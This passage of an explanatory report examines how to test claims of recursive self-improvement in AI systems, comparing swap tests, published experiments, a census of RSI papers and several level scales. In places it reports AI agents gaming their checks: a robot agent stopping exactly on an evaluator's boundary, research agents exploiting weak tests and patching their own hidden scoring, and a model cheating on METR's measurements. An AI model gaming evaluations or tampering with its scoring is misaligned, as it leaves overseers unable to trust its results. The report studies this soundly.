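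The inconclusive outcome would still be evidence against a developer's claim of a two-point advantage, because an interval whose upper end is 1.2 makes an advantage that large unlikely.

Each of these results applies to one starting system and one budget. With ten times the budget, the old procedure might run out of useful things to fix and the new one might do better. The engineers could also repeat the test with the agent as it was at launch, which probably had many more common problems. If they then report an average, they should say which starting systems it covers.

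### Testing for compounding

One successful swap test shows that one improver is better than another. To show compounding, researchers need a series of swap tests in which the gains from better improvers keep growing, and a definition of what is growing. Under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a round shows "recursive gain" if the new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Since an improver may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, the comparison has to be at equal reliability. For example, suppose one generation needs 100 hours of computing to gain 5 points in nine attempts out of ten, the next needs 80 hours and the one after that 64. This would be recursive gain over several generations, which a process must show to count as recursive improvement under the paper's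 definition.

A widening gap between two runs is weaker evidence that a system has become better at improving itself than it looks. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran their MetaRSI framework for five rounds, once with updates to the improver and once without. The run with updates extended its lead every round, to 5.5 points by the end. But its gain per round fell from 7.2 points in round 2 to 1.4 in round 5, while the other run's fell from 4.9 to 0.7, so the extra gain from updating the improver shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding, which is fair if it only means that gains add up. From round 3 onwards, the two runs also started each round from different systems, so the difference in their gains may not be due to the improver alone.

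Researchers can also test how good a new improver is at improving improvers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes letting an updated improver revise itself, then comparing the result with the unrevised improver and with a revision made without the improver's newer knowledge. This is worth testing separately because an improver could be excellent at repairing an email agent but unable to repair its own nightly procedure.

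### What the test costs

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent discovered by AIDE² was better at improving agents than the human-built agent that had discovered it. Each served as the improver in three runs of 50 steps, all from the same starting agent. The total of 300 steps was about three times as many as in the eight-day run that the test was meant to assess, and in each step the candidate has to complete a whole set of research tasks. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and consider a firmer answer prohibitively costly.

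Their difficulty is mostly due to noise. Each agent's search goes differently every time, the scores vary as well, and one change accepted by mistake becomes the basis for everything after it. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results between runs and $d$ the true difference between two improvers, the number of runs per improver needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

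$$n \approx \frac{16}{(d/\sigma)^2}$$

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per improver, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 64. With three runs each, only a difference of roughly three standard deviations can be detected reliably, partly because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Pairing the runs, as the bicycle shop's engineers did, can considerably reduce the number needed.

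The cost per run varies even more than the number of runs. The shop's test uses 288,000 answers for the improvement work and 80,000 for the final scores, which would cost $1,840 at half a cent per answer. If each run required training a new $10 million model, the same 16 runs would cost $160 million. Swap tests are practical for changes to a harness or a small model, but hardly practical for the largest models, where claims of recursion matter most. This may be one reason few studies include a swap test.

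### When improver and system are hard to separate

To run the swap test, researchers must be able to combine any improver with any system. This is easy in the shop, because the nightly procedure is a separate piece of code. One configuration that Qu and colleagues tested, called Self, uses the same model and harness to do the tasks and make the improvements, and each accepted version runs the next round.

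Researchers can save the first and fifth versions of the system, have each work on a fresh copy of the initial system, and compare the results. RSI-Env already has a configuration in which an outside improver stays fixed while it works on a system, and the saved versions could take that role. This test would be incomplete, because a version might be good at improving the original system but poor at improving its own, more complicated successor.

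A better method of self-improvement is harder to separate from greater general ability when a model improves by training on its own answers. If the later model writes training examples for a copy of the earlier one, the copy may get better because it learns from a more capable model. The later model would then do better on the swap test even if its way of choosing and checking examples had not improved. The researchers could reduce this problem by having both models select from the same pool of examples written by a third model.

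Sometimes the system and the improver share only a component. For example, a robot may use one model of its surroundings both to plan its movements and to generate practice data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* then requires researchers to specify which function they are replacing. They could use a new model to generate practice data while the robot keeps planning with the old one.

A proper swap test is impossible for a whole company because its staff can't unlearn what they have learned in the past year. The company could instead assign last year's and this year's AI models at random to comparable research projects with equal budgets. This would measure how much the newer model contributes to improvements, but not how much better the whole company has become at making them.

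## What the tests have shown so far

Few researchers have run a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting system with equal budgets. The Chinese researchers reportedly list three systems as candidates for Level 5: Meta's HyperAgents, Weco AI's AIDE², and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI helped develop. All three rewrite the code around a language model without changing the model's weights, which makes them fairly cheap to test. They differ in how much of the improver can change.

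| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the benchmark, the prompt that decides what to improve, and the rule for choosing which agent to modify |
| HyperAgents | The code of both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes | The model, the tasks and scoring, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agent to modify |
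| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | The models, the tasks and budgets, the acceptance rule and, in the main run, the agent that proposes the changes |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A prompt written by the researchers turns the agent's failures into a proposal for one new feature, and the agent adds it to its own code. The new version is tested on a coding benchmark. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that lowers the score can make a better one possible later. The best agent's ancestors include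 two that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing one. These were notable results in May 2025, but the initial agent was deliberately simple, and models now score close to full marks on SWE-bench.

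Luck probably raised the SWE-bench scores, because they come from tasks that were also used to select agents. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by testing the best agent from each benchmark on the other. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the initial agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the initial agent made every change, to test whether it matters that the improver changes. This version improved at first but soon levelled off, so letting the improver change helped over the whole run. Without a swap test, however, it is unclear whether later agents were better improvers than earlier ones.

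Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because modifying an agent is a programming task. Work on a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, casts some doubt on this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the successor's search as guided by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. Chen and colleagues cite the Huxley-Gödel Machine as evidence that an agent's own score can diverge from how well its descendants perform.

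The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a borderline case for Level 5. The system changes the agent that edits its code, but the prompt used to choose what to improve stays fixed. That prompt is aimed only at better coding, so any gain in the system's ability to improve itself is a side effect.

### HyperAgents

Better coding may help an agent modify itself, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts two agents in one program. One does the tasks, and the other, the improver, can rewrite both. The improver starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. In some runs, it gave itself a record of past scores and a memory. In one memory entry, it noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced,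 and suggested combining the two.

The main experiment ran the system five times, for 100 rounds each. The system had two jobs: predicting whether leading conferences had accepted a paper, and writing the reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. On unseen papers, median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. These figures overstate the gain, since the initial agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half the papers right. An existing AI reviewer designed by people scored 63%. On an unseen robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function. When the initial improver had to make all the changes, the medians were 0% for papers and 0.213 for the robot.

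Zhang and colleagues then gave improvers from finished runs a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. In the experiment that Chen and colleagues examined, each improver brought along the task agent it had been working on, so the starting systems differed and the comparison did not count as a swap test. A revision of the paper dated 3 November 2026 separates the two:

| Task agent at the start | Improver | Median gain after 50 rounds (95% interval) |
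|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.13) |
| From an earlier run | Initial | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.56) |
| Initial | From an earlier run | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.66) |
| From an earlier run | From an earlier run | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.63) |

The first and third rows show the results of a swap test. Both improvers start from the same task agent and stay unchanged for 50 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues score the agents they produce on unseen problems. The difference in scores is large enough to detect with five runs per improver. HyperAgents therefore has the best evidence of a better improver among the three Level 5 candidates.

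The difference is large partly because the initial improver is so poor. The initial task agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the initial improver failed to fix even this in 50 rounds. The later improvers came from runs that had already solved a similar formatting problem for the paper reviews, so some of their advantage may come from knowing about that problem rather than from a better method of improvement. The same number of rounds can also require different amounts of computing, because an improver can change how many model calls it makes in each round.

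The advantage also shrank with time. When the whole system could keep changing for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61 starting from the initial agents and 0.64 starting from the transferred ones, which is well within the noise. The transferred improver saved time, but there is no good evidence that it led to a better grader in the end. In another run, the system started with a grader that people had designed and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. That gain is probably a better guide to what such an improver can do once the obvious faults are gone. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

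### AIDE²

AIDE² runs one improvement loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a machine-learning model, on a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps the rewrite if the research agent's programs then score higher on hidden data.

In the main eight-day run, the loop accepted seven changes, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues also used this human-built agent as the outer agent throughout the run, so the agent making the improvements never changed. Judged by this run alone, AIDE² would not be at Level 5.

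The accepted changes substantially altered the research agent. The initial version always worked on its best solution so far and reread its entire history before each attempt. The final version switches between five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites. It favours the ones that have worked well but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, it also develops its best solution with a different strategy, in case the current strategy has stopped producing gains. It reads a short summary instead of the full history, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

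The four benchmarks not used in the selection provide stronger evidence than the number of accepted changes. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
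| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the initial agent are convincing, including in weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The final agent also did at least as well as the human-built agent on every benchmark, although the difference on FML-Bench is much smaller than the noise. Most of the progress came in the first 47 steps, and the two changes accepted after that produced a clear improvement only on ALE-Bench.

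A hidden scoring script for one of the selection tasks abandoned every test case if a single one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues consider the patch a repair, which seems fair, but it may account for part of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778. It also shows that the agent is not fully separated from its evaluator, because its code can affect its own hidden scoring. The patch does not affect the four outside benchmarks.

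The agents also became less likely to exploit weak tests, although the loop had not selected for this. In one experiment, they had to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Srikanth and colleagues then checked whether at least half of the speed-up remained when the programs were used in real training code. The initial agent's programs failed this check in 21 of 38 cases, the final agent's in 12 and the human-built agent's in 15. The drop from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the final agent's three-case lead over the human-built agent could easily be due to chance.

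The swap test was the only one that used a discovered agent as an improver. Srikanth and colleagues used the agent from step 47 both as the starting system and as one of the two improvers. The two improvers finished almost level, but the result is inconclusive because each had only three runs. The discovered agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, which may also be chance. Nothing suggests that the discovered agent is much worse at the job, which is impressive given the two years of engineering behind the human-built one, but recursion would require it to be better.

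### A robot agent that rewrites its own instructions

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* describes a November 2026 experiment that is small enough to repeat several times. A language model controls a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. The system can change only the rules and facts in the model's instructions, and every fact must cite something the robot measured. The improver, also a language model, studies failed attempts and rewrites the instructions. The system keeps the new version if the robot passes at least three more validation attempts than with the old one, without having more unsafe attempts.

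The researchers then tested the instructions on 33 tasks of eleven kinds that the improver had never seen, with three attempts at each task. The robot passed 42 of these 99 attempts with its starting instructions, and between 60 and 84 after each of five improvement runs. An earlier run, with the first version of the procedure, had produced no improvement.

People had revised the procedure between earlier runs, in some cases after seeing held-out results. The best evidence therefore comes from six later runs in which the researchers did not change the procedures. Four of these runs gained 24 to 42 attempts and the other two kept the starting instructions, so the loop often works but not always.

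The robot mostly learned to complete tasks with fewer requests to the language model. Each attempt allowed 14 requests, and every failure with the starting instructions happened because the robot ran out. The improved instructions had the model plan a whole movement, from approaching an object to putting it down, in a single request. When the researchers allowed 20 requests, the robot passed 68 attempts with the starting instructions and 83 to 89 with three improved versions, a smaller advantage than under the 14-request limit. The improvement did not carry over to another language model, with which the robot passed 21 attempts using the starting instructions and 13 using an improved version.

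The system could also rewrite the method that its improver follows. The first rewrites filled up with tips for operating this robot, and none did better than the original. The researchers then required the method to work for any robot. One rewrite passed 112 of 144 validation attempts, compared with 83 for the original method, and the system adopted it. However, an almost identically worded version of the original method had passed 117 in the first round of this experiment, so its score of 83 may have been due to chance.

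To check, the researchers ran a swap test with three fresh runs of each method, all beginning with the starting instructions. The table shows how many held-out attempts passed, out of 99.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 42 | 82 | 42 | 55 |
| Rewritten method | 79 | 84 | 66 | 76 |

The rewritten method looks better, mainly because it produced an improvement every time. But there are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and three of them would give the rewritten method a total at least as high as the one it got. If the two methods were equally good, a result like this would therefore occur 15% of the time. On a second held-out set, the figure was 10%. With only three runs each, it would have been 5% even if the rewritten method's scores had all been higher than the other method's. The rewritten method may well be better at making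 improvements, but the experiment does not establish this.

The rewritten method also failed a safety condition that the researchers had set in advance. The gripper touched the table in two held-out attempts with instructions from the rewritten method, and in none with instructions from the original. Two contacts are too few to show that the rewritten method is less safe, especially as the robot ran out of requests less often and so had more chances to touch the table. The contacts happened because part of the gripper extends 12 millimetres below the point whose position the tools report, so the system had no measurement from which to learn the safe distance.

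### How often studies report such tests

The census by Chen and colleagues covers preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract contains "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 114 studies that met its criteria, 90 describe their own systems as RSI. Most of these 90 test the final system in some way beyond the development tasks, but far fewer use stricter tests:

- 54 studies (60%) test it on tasks that played no part in selection.
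- 33 (37%) compare the loop with another use of the same budget.
- 20 (22%) report two or more runs of the whole loop with independently tested results.

Another 66 studies report a single run or do not give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain another run would reproduce.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. Chen and colleagues sorted them by the comparison they report:

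| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical starts, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, identical starts, no stated match in budget | 3 |
| A changing improver against a fixed one over a whole run | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four studies in the first row are mostly favourable. In the second round of the MetaRSI experiment, both improvers started from the same system, and the updated one gained 2.3 points more. In Sivia, the learned procedure for updating skills did better than the initial one on the same skill. STOP, a 2024 system that applies a program-improving program to itself, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The evidence from MASS is weaker because it reports gains according to model judges but flat results on two benchmarks with executable tests.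 Better improvers are therefore possible in some settings, but four studies are too few to show how common they are.

The census closed before the robot experiment and the new HyperAgents comparison came out. AIDE² is not among the 26 because Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test but did not claim that their new improver was better.

### How reliable the census is

An AI assistant did most of the coding. It read each paper and proposed an answer to every item in the codebook, such as whether the study had used its test tasks for selection. In the random sample of 30 studies that a person also coded, the two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. The third reader, who did not know which answers came from the AI, sided with the person 174 times. The AI was therefore wrong about 19% of the time, assuming the answers they agreed on were correct.

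Chen and colleagues corrected the sample, clarified the rules and recoded the affected items in the other studies, again with AI assistance. No person checked most of those answers individually. The remaining errors probably make the studies look better than they are. Among all eligible studies, 41% of those in the corrected sample tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, compared with 64% of the rest. The true share for the 90 RSI studies may therefore be well below 60%.

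The figure for repeated runs may also be too high. In the corrected sample, 14% of studies reported two or more independently tested runs, compared with 25% of the other studies, though the difference could be due to chance. Within the sample, fully held-out tests were still more common than repeated runs. Ten studies had only a fully held-out test, and two had only repeated runs.

The figures for improver comparisons are more reliable. A second coder, who did not see the first set of answers, examined every study that claimed a better improver or appeared to test one. The two sets of answers gave the same type of comparison in 81% of cases, and Chen and colleagues used the second set with one stricter rule about identical starts. Some of the remaining decisions are debatable, particularly those about whether budgets matched. But even if all three studies in the second row of the table had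 matched budgets, only 7 of the 26 would have run a proper swap test.

### Failed, inconclusive and missing tests

The other 19 studies that claim a better improver do not report a swap test. Their improvers may be better, and the comparisons with a fixed improver are some evidence of this, but each result could have another explanation. The tests of AIDE² and the robot's rewritten method are inconclusive, but they are more informative than no test because they make a very large advantage or disadvantage less likely and indicate how many more runs a clear answer would take.

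Some loops failed when their product was tested. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, every accepted change had passed several checks, but the robot did not complete its target task once in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted the target as reached once the robot was inside a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface. In other cases, the gains were real but did not last. Over three rounds, ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings, reduced the error rate on its training data from 39.6% to 21.3%. But its average gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when it got worse on three of the seven.

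Chen and colleagues found that in 24 of the 114 studies, at least one development gain carried over only partly or not at all. This count is not a failure rate, because some of the 24 cases concern a baseline or a rejected candidate, and most of the 90 RSI studies do not report the paired scores needed to detect such a problem.

Researchers may also have left out tests that went badly. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some kind of comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those 23. That would be surprising if researchers published unfavourable comparisons as readily as favourable ones, although a study with an unfavourable result would also be less likely to claim a better improver.

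## How the five levels compare with other scales of self-improvement

At least five scales of self-improvement have a third level, and each defines it differently. On the Chinese researchers' scale, a Level 3 system chooses what to practise. On the scale in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, an L3 agent revises its own method of updating. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also requires evidence that the revised method works better. On the robot scale of Zhou and colleagues, an L3 system's method of improvement doesn't change.

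The level numbers don't match across scales because some scales are based on who runs the improvement process, and others on which part of the system changes or how strong the evidence is.

### Who runs the process

In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that audited RSI claims) grade systems by who or what checks their improvements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, a program or model provides the feedback, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review.

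The survey's scale can reverse the order of the five levels, although the two sound similar, because it grades systems by who checks a change rather than by who works it out. Suppose the bicycle shop's engineers approve every change their Level 5 agent makes, including changes to its nightly procedure. The agent then has a human in the loop, which is the lowest degree of autonomy on the survey's scale. The Level 1 spam filter that retrains every night is a closed loop, the highest degree, if nobody reviews its updates.

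Chen and colleagues also sort papers by what improves. They put 393 papers under behaviour during deployment, 340 under training, 318 under the evaluator, 139 under AI research itself, and 60 under theory, limits and safety. They are most concerned about closed loops that rewrite their own evaluator, because no fixed standard then remains outside the system. Such loops are rare, and nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop. This is a rough impression, because one annotator sorted the papers, largely by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, and an abstract may not mention who approves a change.

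The survey also summarises a spectrum from Anthropic that runs from people writing all the code to agents designing and training their successors. At the third stage, an agent writes code on its own. The spectrum ranks stages by how much work people delegate, so a laboratory could be far along it while its staff still decide on every change to the model.

The *ZGCM-1* team rated its own agents' autonomy separately for each kind of task, from Level 2 for architecture and learning algorithms to Level 4 for experimentation and deployment. The contributors who gave the 99 ratings knew how often their agents had needed help, which an outsider would struggle to find out. But they all worked on the same project and shared a harness that already contained tested scripts and lessons from earlier debugging. Some of the autonomy in running experiments may be due to those scripts, and a team that started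 without them might give lower ratings.

### What part of the system changes

At L0 on the vision scale, an agent that reads scanned invoices follows a fixed workflow, such as finding the total and copying it. At L1, it can adapt within a task, for example by zooming in when the total is blurred, but it doesn't carry the change over to the next invoice. At L2, it learns from a month of errors and keeps the result, perhaps as a new rule or retrained weights. At L3, it also revises how it learns from errors and uses the new method in later updates.

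If $A_k$ is the agent after $k$ updates, $E_k$ its experience so far and $U$ the updater that turns experience into a new version, then an L2 agent follows

$$A_{k+1} = U_0(A_k, E_k)$$

with the same updater $U_0$ every time. An L3 agent follows

$$A_{k+1} = U_k(A_k, E_k), \qquad U_{k+1} = \Gamma(U_k, A_k, E_k)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the procedure that revises the updater. $\Gamma$ can be a fixed mechanism separate from the updater, and it doesn't have to change the whole updater. Retraining an evaluator is enough if its scores guide the next update.

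This makes L3 easier to reach than Level 5. Engineers could write a program that retrains the invoice agent's evaluator every Sunday on the latest errors. The updater would change with experience, as L3 requires, but the engineers would have decided what to change and how and when to change it. So the agent could be at the top of the vision scale and at Level 1 of the Chinese one.

Another survey, by Wang and colleagues, has levels from L0, changes in a system's outputs, to L4, changes in its evaluation criteria. The audit of RSI claims by Chen and colleagues draws on this survey but records four kinds of change separately: to the current answer, to anything the system retains, to the improver and to the evaluator. A study can report several of these at once. Separate records seem better for describing a system, because one that changes its evaluator but not its improver is hard to place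 on a single scale.

### How strong the evidence is

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains its levels with the example of a robot that learns to grasp objects. The evidence is at L0 if the robot adjusts its grip during one attempt and the adjustment disappears at the next reset. It is at L1 if failed grasps lead to a lasting change and the robot then does better in later, independent attempts. It is at L2 if the system detects that it has too few examples of objects slipping, changes how it collects examples, and uses the new procedure in later training. L3 also requires the new procedure to beat the old one in a swap test.

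The survey, which cites the Chinese preprint, treats autonomy and strength of evidence as different aspects of improvement. It records human involvement separately from level, so a robot that needs constant help can have a higher level than a fully autonomous one. On this scale, a new experiment can raise a system's level without any change to the system. If we apply the definitions to software, HyperAgents was at L2 before its November swap test and arguably at L3 afterwards, depending on whether equal numbers of rounds count as matched resources.

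Zhou and colleagues combine several criteria. Their middle four levels form a grid:

| | Gains on one task | Gains across several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's abilities change | L1 | L3 |
| The improvement procedure changes too | L2 | L4 |

L0 covers robots that keep no changes of their own, including those that still rely on people to drive their improvement. L5 requires everything in L4 plus independent, controlled evidence that each revised procedure produces better improvements than the one before. Zhou and colleagues found no work that meets this standard.

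Moving up this scale can mean becoming less recursive. A robot that rewrites its training procedure while learning to fold towels is at L2, while one that learns to fold towels and stack plates with a fixed procedure is at L3. This order makes sense for a factory owner, because a robot with broader skills is more useful, but someone looking for recursion would rank the first robot higher.

### One robot on six scales

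The table applies each definition to the simulated robot arm that rewrote its own instructions and later the method for rewriting them. The arm is a good test case because all the definitions can be applied to it.

| Scale | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese researchers' five levels | Level 2, with one feature of Level 5 | The system diagnoses failures and writes the fixes but does not choose its tasks. It also adopted a new improvement method. |
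| Chen and colleagues' survey | Human on the loop | Automatic tests select the changes, and researchers examine the results. |
| *ZGCM-1* | No single level | Each kind of work, such as diagnosis or task design, would need its own rating. |
| *Vision in the Era of Agents* | L3 | Later rounds use a revised updater. |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | L2 | The revised method governs later updates, but the swap test was inconclusive. |
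| Zhou and colleagues | L4 | The method changed, and the gains covered several kinds of task. |

These placements don't contradict each other. The robot is at L3 on the vision scale and L2 on the evidence scale because its improver changed. The evidence scale has one more level above L2, for proof that the change helped. Zhou and colleagues' number is higher because two of their levels are about the range of tasks.

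Small changes to the experiment would affect different rows. A larger swap test that clearly favoured the new method would raise the robot to L3 on the evidence scale without changing its level on the Chinese scale. Letting the robot choose its own practice tasks would raise it to Level 3 on the Chinese scale but would not affect the evidence. If a researcher had to approve every rewrite, only the survey's grade would clearly change, to human in the loop.

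### OpenAI's RSI Index

Companies also publish scores for how well a model does AI research. OpenAI's RSI Index combines internal tests based on real research tasks, such as debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, and improving another model. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported these results for the three new models and the older GPT-5.5, all in per cent:

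| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| KernelGen 1P | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| NanoGPT | 9.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| **RSI Index** | **57.9** | **56.3** | **41.9** | **41.7** |

The announcement gives no formula for the index. Sol's four test scores average about 47, well below its index of 57.9. Luna scored lower than GPT-5.5 on three tests and only 0.8 points higher on the fourth, yet its index is slightly higher. No weighted average of the four tests gives the published index for all four models, so OpenAI must rescale some scores or include tests that it did not list. Readers therefore can't convert 57.9% into a share of research tasks completed.

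Comparing models is more useful. Sol's index is 16.2 points above GPT-5.5's, and Sol did better on every listed test. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later flagship model, do not include an RSI Index, so that model can't be added to the comparison.

### The Vals RSI Index

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) has a similar name but is a separate test, with published tasks and results for 27 models, including later ones. Each model works on four research problems without human help and submits one result per problem. It gets 12 to 30 hours, depending on the problem, and a fixed amount of computing. The starting point scores 0, a reference result 0.5 and the theoretical best 1. The index is the average of the four scores.

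| Problem | Starting point | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.24 | 1.25, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve a program that trains a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.37 | 0.85 | 0.82, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve the harness of an AI judge (agreement on grades) | 50% | 93.6% | 81.5%, GPT-6 Sol |
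| Train an existing model to do financial research (score on unseen tasks) | 35.4% | 59.4% | 44.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2's four scores average about 0.38, the highest of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol's index is 0.24, which puts it 14th.

The reference point differs between tasks, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model is halfway to any particular goal. For training a language model, the reference is a human result published in 2019, and for financial research it is another AI model's score. Equal steps on the scale can also represent very different gains. GPT-6 Astra received 0.08 for raising the financial model's score from 35.38% to 35.46%, which is practically no change.

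Vals AI ran each model only once per problem, so small differences in rank mean little. Qwen 3.8 Max's harness for the AI judge scored 73.2%, 74.6% and 70.7% in three evaluations of the same final version. After similar variation appeared during its work, Qwen began testing unchanged copies alongside its candidates to see how much of an apparent gain was noise.

Sol's scores of 57.9% and 0.24 are compatible because the tasks and scoring differ. On OpenAI's test of training another model, Sol scored 50.3%. On the corresponding problem from Vals AI, the score of the model Sol trained fell from 35.4% to 33.8%, and Sol received 0.

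According to Vals AI, the agents were best at running experiments and correcting misleading measurements, but lacked the judgment to find and pursue more promising directions. This matches the ZGCM-1 team's ratings. The best submissions mostly combined and tuned known techniques. That was enough to beat the 2019 reference for training a language model, so a model can make useful progress in AI research without inventing a new method.

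### Why neither score measures progress towards RSI

The Vals RSI Index resembles a swap test. An older and a newer model start from the same program and have the same time and computing for experiments. Vals AI scores their results on unseen data in three of the four problems. On the language-model problem, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.11 bits per byte and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.83. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at improving such programs, even though the results come from single runs.

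The result doesn't show how the newer model became better, so it isn't evidence of recursion. It would have been the same if people had done all the work on Opus 5.5. To show recursion, researchers would have to trace part of the newer model's advantage to improvements that the older model made.

Measuring progress toward RSI as a percentage would also require a meaningful 100%. A full score on either index would mean that a model had done as well as possible on a particular set of research problems. People chose those problems, and a model that solved them all could still be at Level 1 if people also decided how to use the results. A weak model, meanwhile, can be at Level 5 with a very low score.

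A score can still show that a model is probably not capable enough to run the whole process. METR (2026) did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Its own measurement had become very uncertain after it discarded attempts in which Sol had cheated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed Sol below the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

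### Which scale to use

A manager who wants to know whether a person will see a change before it takes effect should use the grades of human involvement from the survey of 1,250 papers. A laboratory deciding which work still needs its best researchers would learn more from task-by-task ratings like those for ZGCM-1. An engineer who has to keep earlier versions of a system needs to know which parts change, since restoring the weights won't undo a change to the updater. Anyone who hears that a system is getting better at improving itself should look for L3 on the evidence scale. The two indices are most useful for choosing a model to do research.

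The five-level scale is best for finding out how much of the improvement process people have handed over to AI. Unlike the vision scale, it separates choosing how to change from choosing what to learn. An agent that practises on assigned tasks and one that designs its own could both be at L2 on the vision scale. The five levels also include learning from real use, where a mistake can affect customers before anyone notices.

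Another advantage of the five levels is that people can assign them from records. A swap test on the largest models could cost more than $100 million, so a company might hand over nearly all of its model development to its AI system before anyone had evidence for L3. The system would stay at L2 on the evidence scale however much control the company gave up, while the five levels would reflect each step of the handover.

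The main weakness of the five levels is that they rank several separate responsibilities in a single order. The robot arm chose its fixes and changed its improver without choosing its tasks, so no single level fully describes it. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey that warns against combining independent dimensions into a single ladder of autonomy, and that warning applies to the five levels.

Giving systems a second level for the evidence would solve part of this problem. HyperAgents and AIDE² are both reported candidates for Level 5, but on the evidence scale, HyperAgents is arguably at L3, while the main run of AIDE² is only at L1 because its improver never changed.

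## What a level says about risk and human control

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports that he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and then to improve it. The AI trained the model, then chose and tested the improvements without further help. The model was still poor, largely because an ordinary user gets little computing power. A leading company could give the same two instructions to a stronger AI with a whole data centre without changing the division of work between people and AI.

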